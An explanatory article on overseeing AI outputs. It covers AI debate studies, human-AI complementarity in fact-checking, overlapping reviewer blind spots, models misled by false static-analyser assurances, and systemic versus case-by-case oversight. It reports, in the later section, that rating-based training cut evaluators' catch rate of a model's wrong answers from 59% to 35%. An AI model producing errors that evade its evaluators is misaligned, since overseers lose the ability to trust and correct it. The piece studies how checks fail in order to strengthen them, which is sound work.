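In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to point out the other's mistakes, including some the person would have missed.

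In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The models had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time without help, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%.

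The researchers also made the models more persuasive and tested them on AI judges. The judges' verdicts became more accurate when the models debated and less accurate when a single model advised. Training tends to make models more persuasive, whether or not anyone intends it. If human judges respond the same way, a rater who hears only one side will do worse as models improve, and a rater who hears both sides may do better.

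The conditions favoured debate, though, because one of the two answers was always right, the quotations were verified, and the 21 judges had passed a selection stage. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 experiment in which AI arguments for different answers on a difficult multiple-choice test didn't help people at all. Jain and colleagues tried a single round of opposing arguments on factual claims, and it neither improved nor worsened people's accuracy. They interpret earlier work as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

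*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) again found that debate beat a single adviser, with human judges right 70.1% of the time. AI judges given human-like personas were right up to 78.5% of the time. Debate is therefore a promising way to pass information to a judge who lacks it, but it is less useful for a rater who already has the contract and doesn't read it closely.

### When people and AI do better together

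A human checker adds something only if the person and the AI together outperform the better of the two working alone, which researchers call complementarity. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that complementarity doesn't happen by default, and that human-AI teams often do worse than one party would alone. Gains are more likely when people are already better than the AI, or when the AI does only part of a task.

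Jain and colleagues looked for a part of a task where people had that advantage. They asked people and an AI fact-checker to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Overall, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

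The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were correct about 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. If the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

One kind of help, showing people only search results and quotations from web pages, avoided this trade-off. With it, people were right 79.3% of the time where the AI was right and 64.0% where it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% without help. In a follow-up that collected more ratings per sentence, this help raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. That is about 167 errors on 1,918 sentences, compared with the 236 the AI would have made alone.

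In a later round with more practiced raters, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. A developer who chose a form of help in the first month and never tested it again could end up making its raters less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested more recent models on a wider range of tasks. They collected 3,957 questions on topics such as facts, bias, deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. At least one of the two answers was right for 78.0% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing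 between them would have scored almost 13 points higher than the model alone.

Some committees had AI help. One method showed three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the question into smaller ones and answered the ones the AI was confident about.

| Help | Committee accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | – |
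| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | – |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's help, the share of questions that either the committee or the AI got right fell from 78.0% to about 72%. On detailed unsafe plans, committees recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% of the time with it.

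The researchers had tried to prevent this by showing the three answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. But when the AI's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the drop. They also tried 260 combinations of methods for choosing between the human and the AI answer, but the software couldn't identify when to use the corrections people had made. Even with the best rule picked for each combination after the test, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

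### What a second checker adds

A company could try to make up for missed errors by adding checkers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. If two such programmers check the same code and miss defects independently, both miss 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37%, so at least one catches about 63%. If they miss exactly the same defects, they still catch only 39%.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how often a flaw gets past both the AI that writes code and the AI that checks it. It works equally well for two checkers:

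Share missed by both = (share missed by the first × share missed by the second) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the same errors tend to get past both checkers. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the mistakes of people and models, and 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. Two checkers who each catch 39% of defects would together catch 63% if their misses were independent, but fewer if their misses overlapped this much.

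| Overlap between the two checkers' misses | Defects caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Correlation of 0.41 | 53% |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 49% |
| Complete | 39% |

Two people checking the same work tend to miss the same errors, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and each person catches 70% of them, while the other half are hard and each person catches 8%. One person catches 39% of all errors on average. Two people catch 91% of the easy errors but only about 15% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Ten people would catch about 78%, whereas we would predict more than 99% if we assumed that each person had an independent 39% chance of catching any error.

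A company can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by seeding work with known errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the reviewers failed independently. If each reviewer misses 61 of 100 seeded defects, both would be expected to miss about 37 of the same ones. If both miss 47, the ratio is about 1.26, and the second reviewer catches fewer of the first reviewer's misses than the company assumed.

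The rule for combining verdicts matters too. If one objection is enough to reject an output, five independent checkers who each reject 10% of correct outputs would together reject 41% of them. A majority vote avoids most of these false rejections, but it fails on errors that most people miss. With three independent checkers who each catch 39% of defects, a majority would catch only 34%, fewer than one checker working alone. Majority votes helped in the fact-checking experiment because most raters were usually right.

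Shared AI help increases the overlap because both reviewers work from the same list of suspected faults. If the AI overlooks a defect, both have less reason to look for it. Suppose an AI critic flags 60 of 100 defects. Reviewers who use it catch 85% of the flagged defects and 20% of the rest, while reviewers without it catch 39% of each group. The drop from 39% to 20% is close to what Shi and colleagues found when the AI was wrong.

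| Reviewers | Flagged defects caught (of 60) | Unflagged defects caught (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One without the critic | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| One with the critic | 51 | 8 | 59 |
| Two without the critic | 38 | 25 | 63 |
| Two with the critic | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| One with and one without | 55 | 20 | 75 |

The critic clearly helps in this example, but once one reviewer has it, the second is slightly more useful without it. That two-defect advantage depends on the numbers chosen, and a better critic could reverse it. The difference in how many unflagged defects get found matters more, because nobody else is likely to find them.

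Separate teams don't guarantee different mistakes either. Ghanem points out that organisations with different owners, managers and budgets can use the same AI model, or models trained on much the same data. These organisations would look independent but miss many of the same errors.

### Do AI checkers remove the problem?

AI checkers don't get bored, and the fact-checking experiment showed that on some tasks they are already more accurate than the people they would replace. But they may share the blind spots of the model they check, and they can overrely on other software.

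The evidence is fairly consistent that AI models share blind spots. Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, but their mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. At least one of the two models was right on 74.9% of the test questions, compared with 78 to 79% for a model paired with a human committee. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, replacing people with a second model could raise average accuracy but leave more errors uncaught.

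Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI models overrely on a tool by asking them to look for security flaws in short pieces of code. The models also received notes from a static analyser, which is software that examines code without running it. Some notes were true and others were false. A false assurance was a note that the code contained a safety check it lacked, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. The model could have refuted either by reading the code.

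The harm came from false assurances. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it. With deepseek-chat, accuracy on code without the flaw rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check in response to the alarm and found it.

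This resembles the errors of omission that people make with automated aids, since a note that everything is in order gives the reader no reason to look further. Two of the first four models tested weren't misled, but they labelled most code as flawed whatever the notes said, so a reassuring note had little chance to change their answer.

Telling models to be careful didn't reliably help. The most promising instruction was to treat assurances as claims to verify, but it failed on new code. It worked better to check each note against the code in one request, then ask for the final judgement in a second request with the refuted notes marked. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

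The study covers only C and C++ functions viewed in isolation, and Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so it doesn't show how often real tools mislead models. It does give developers a clear reason to verify a tool's assurances before its alarms. A pipeline that double-checks only what the tool flags will miss false assurances, which are the more harmful mistakes.

Some checks, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification or a test that runs the program, don't depend on human or AI judgement. They can fail for different reasons than a language model does. Ghanem argues that such tools restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. They can't cover a fault that nobody thought to specify.

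### Should people keep judging individual outputs?

One view is that people remain a useful check as long as someone measures how often they fail and allows for it. Imperfect checkers can still show how good a system is. If a company knows its reviewers' detection and false alarm rates from seeded errors, it can estimate the true error rate from the share of outputs they reject:

True error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

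Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors, wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs, and reject 13% of all outputs. The true error rate is then (13 − 10) ÷ (40 − 10), or 10%. Of every 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 40 of them and miss 60. The company still doesn't know which 60 were missed, but it knows the system makes 2.5 times as many errors as the reviewers caught, and it can decide whether to use the system for the task at all.

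The estimated error rate is only as accurate as the detection rate used to calculate it. If reviewers actually catch 30% of errors, the same rejections imply an error rate of 15%. Training a model on human ratings adds to the problem because it can change the errors people see. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators caught 59% of one model's wrong answers before the model had this training and 35% afterwards. A developer therefore has to repeat the measurement with errors from the current model, as with a product trial.

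Others would move people away from judging individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour across many cases and then retrain or redesign it. For example, a hospital team could compare a month of reports with biopsy results and find errors that every radiologist missed.

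Ghanem would let AI systems work without case-by-case human approval when mistakes are minor, reversible and easy to check for automatically. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working on their own found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Having a person approve each repair by eye might have slowed the work with little benefit. Ghanem would still have people decide what a system is supposed to do, take responsibility for its results and stop it if needed.

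This approach still depends on human judgement, but in fewer places. Experts have to establish the right answers against which a team measures the system, and they can miss errors too. But they can spend an hour on each of 200 sampled cases, which no company could afford for 200,000. However, systemic oversight usually comes too late for the person affected by a particular mistake. For example, a better model next month doesn't help a café owner who is already tied to a supplier for another year.

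The choice between these approaches depends on whether people still outperform the AI on some cases and whether anyone can identify those cases in advance. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's low confidence identified them, and human judgement made the system more accurate. Across the wider range of tasks that Shi and colleagues studied, no method identified them reliably. If a developer can identify such cases, the experiments support sending them to people with the evidence but without the AI's verdict. If not, asking people to approve every output may do little except make the AI appear to be under human control.

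Even then, a system can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the café owner's contract requires the supplier to *receive* her notice by 1 November, and the assistant's makers have instructed it to find the last day for *sending* notice. It might correctly report that a letter sent on 1 November would be late and propose 30 October, allowing two days for the post. If the makers never considered that the supplier's office closes at weekends, every human and AI checker following their instructions could confirm that date, and the notice could still arrive too late.
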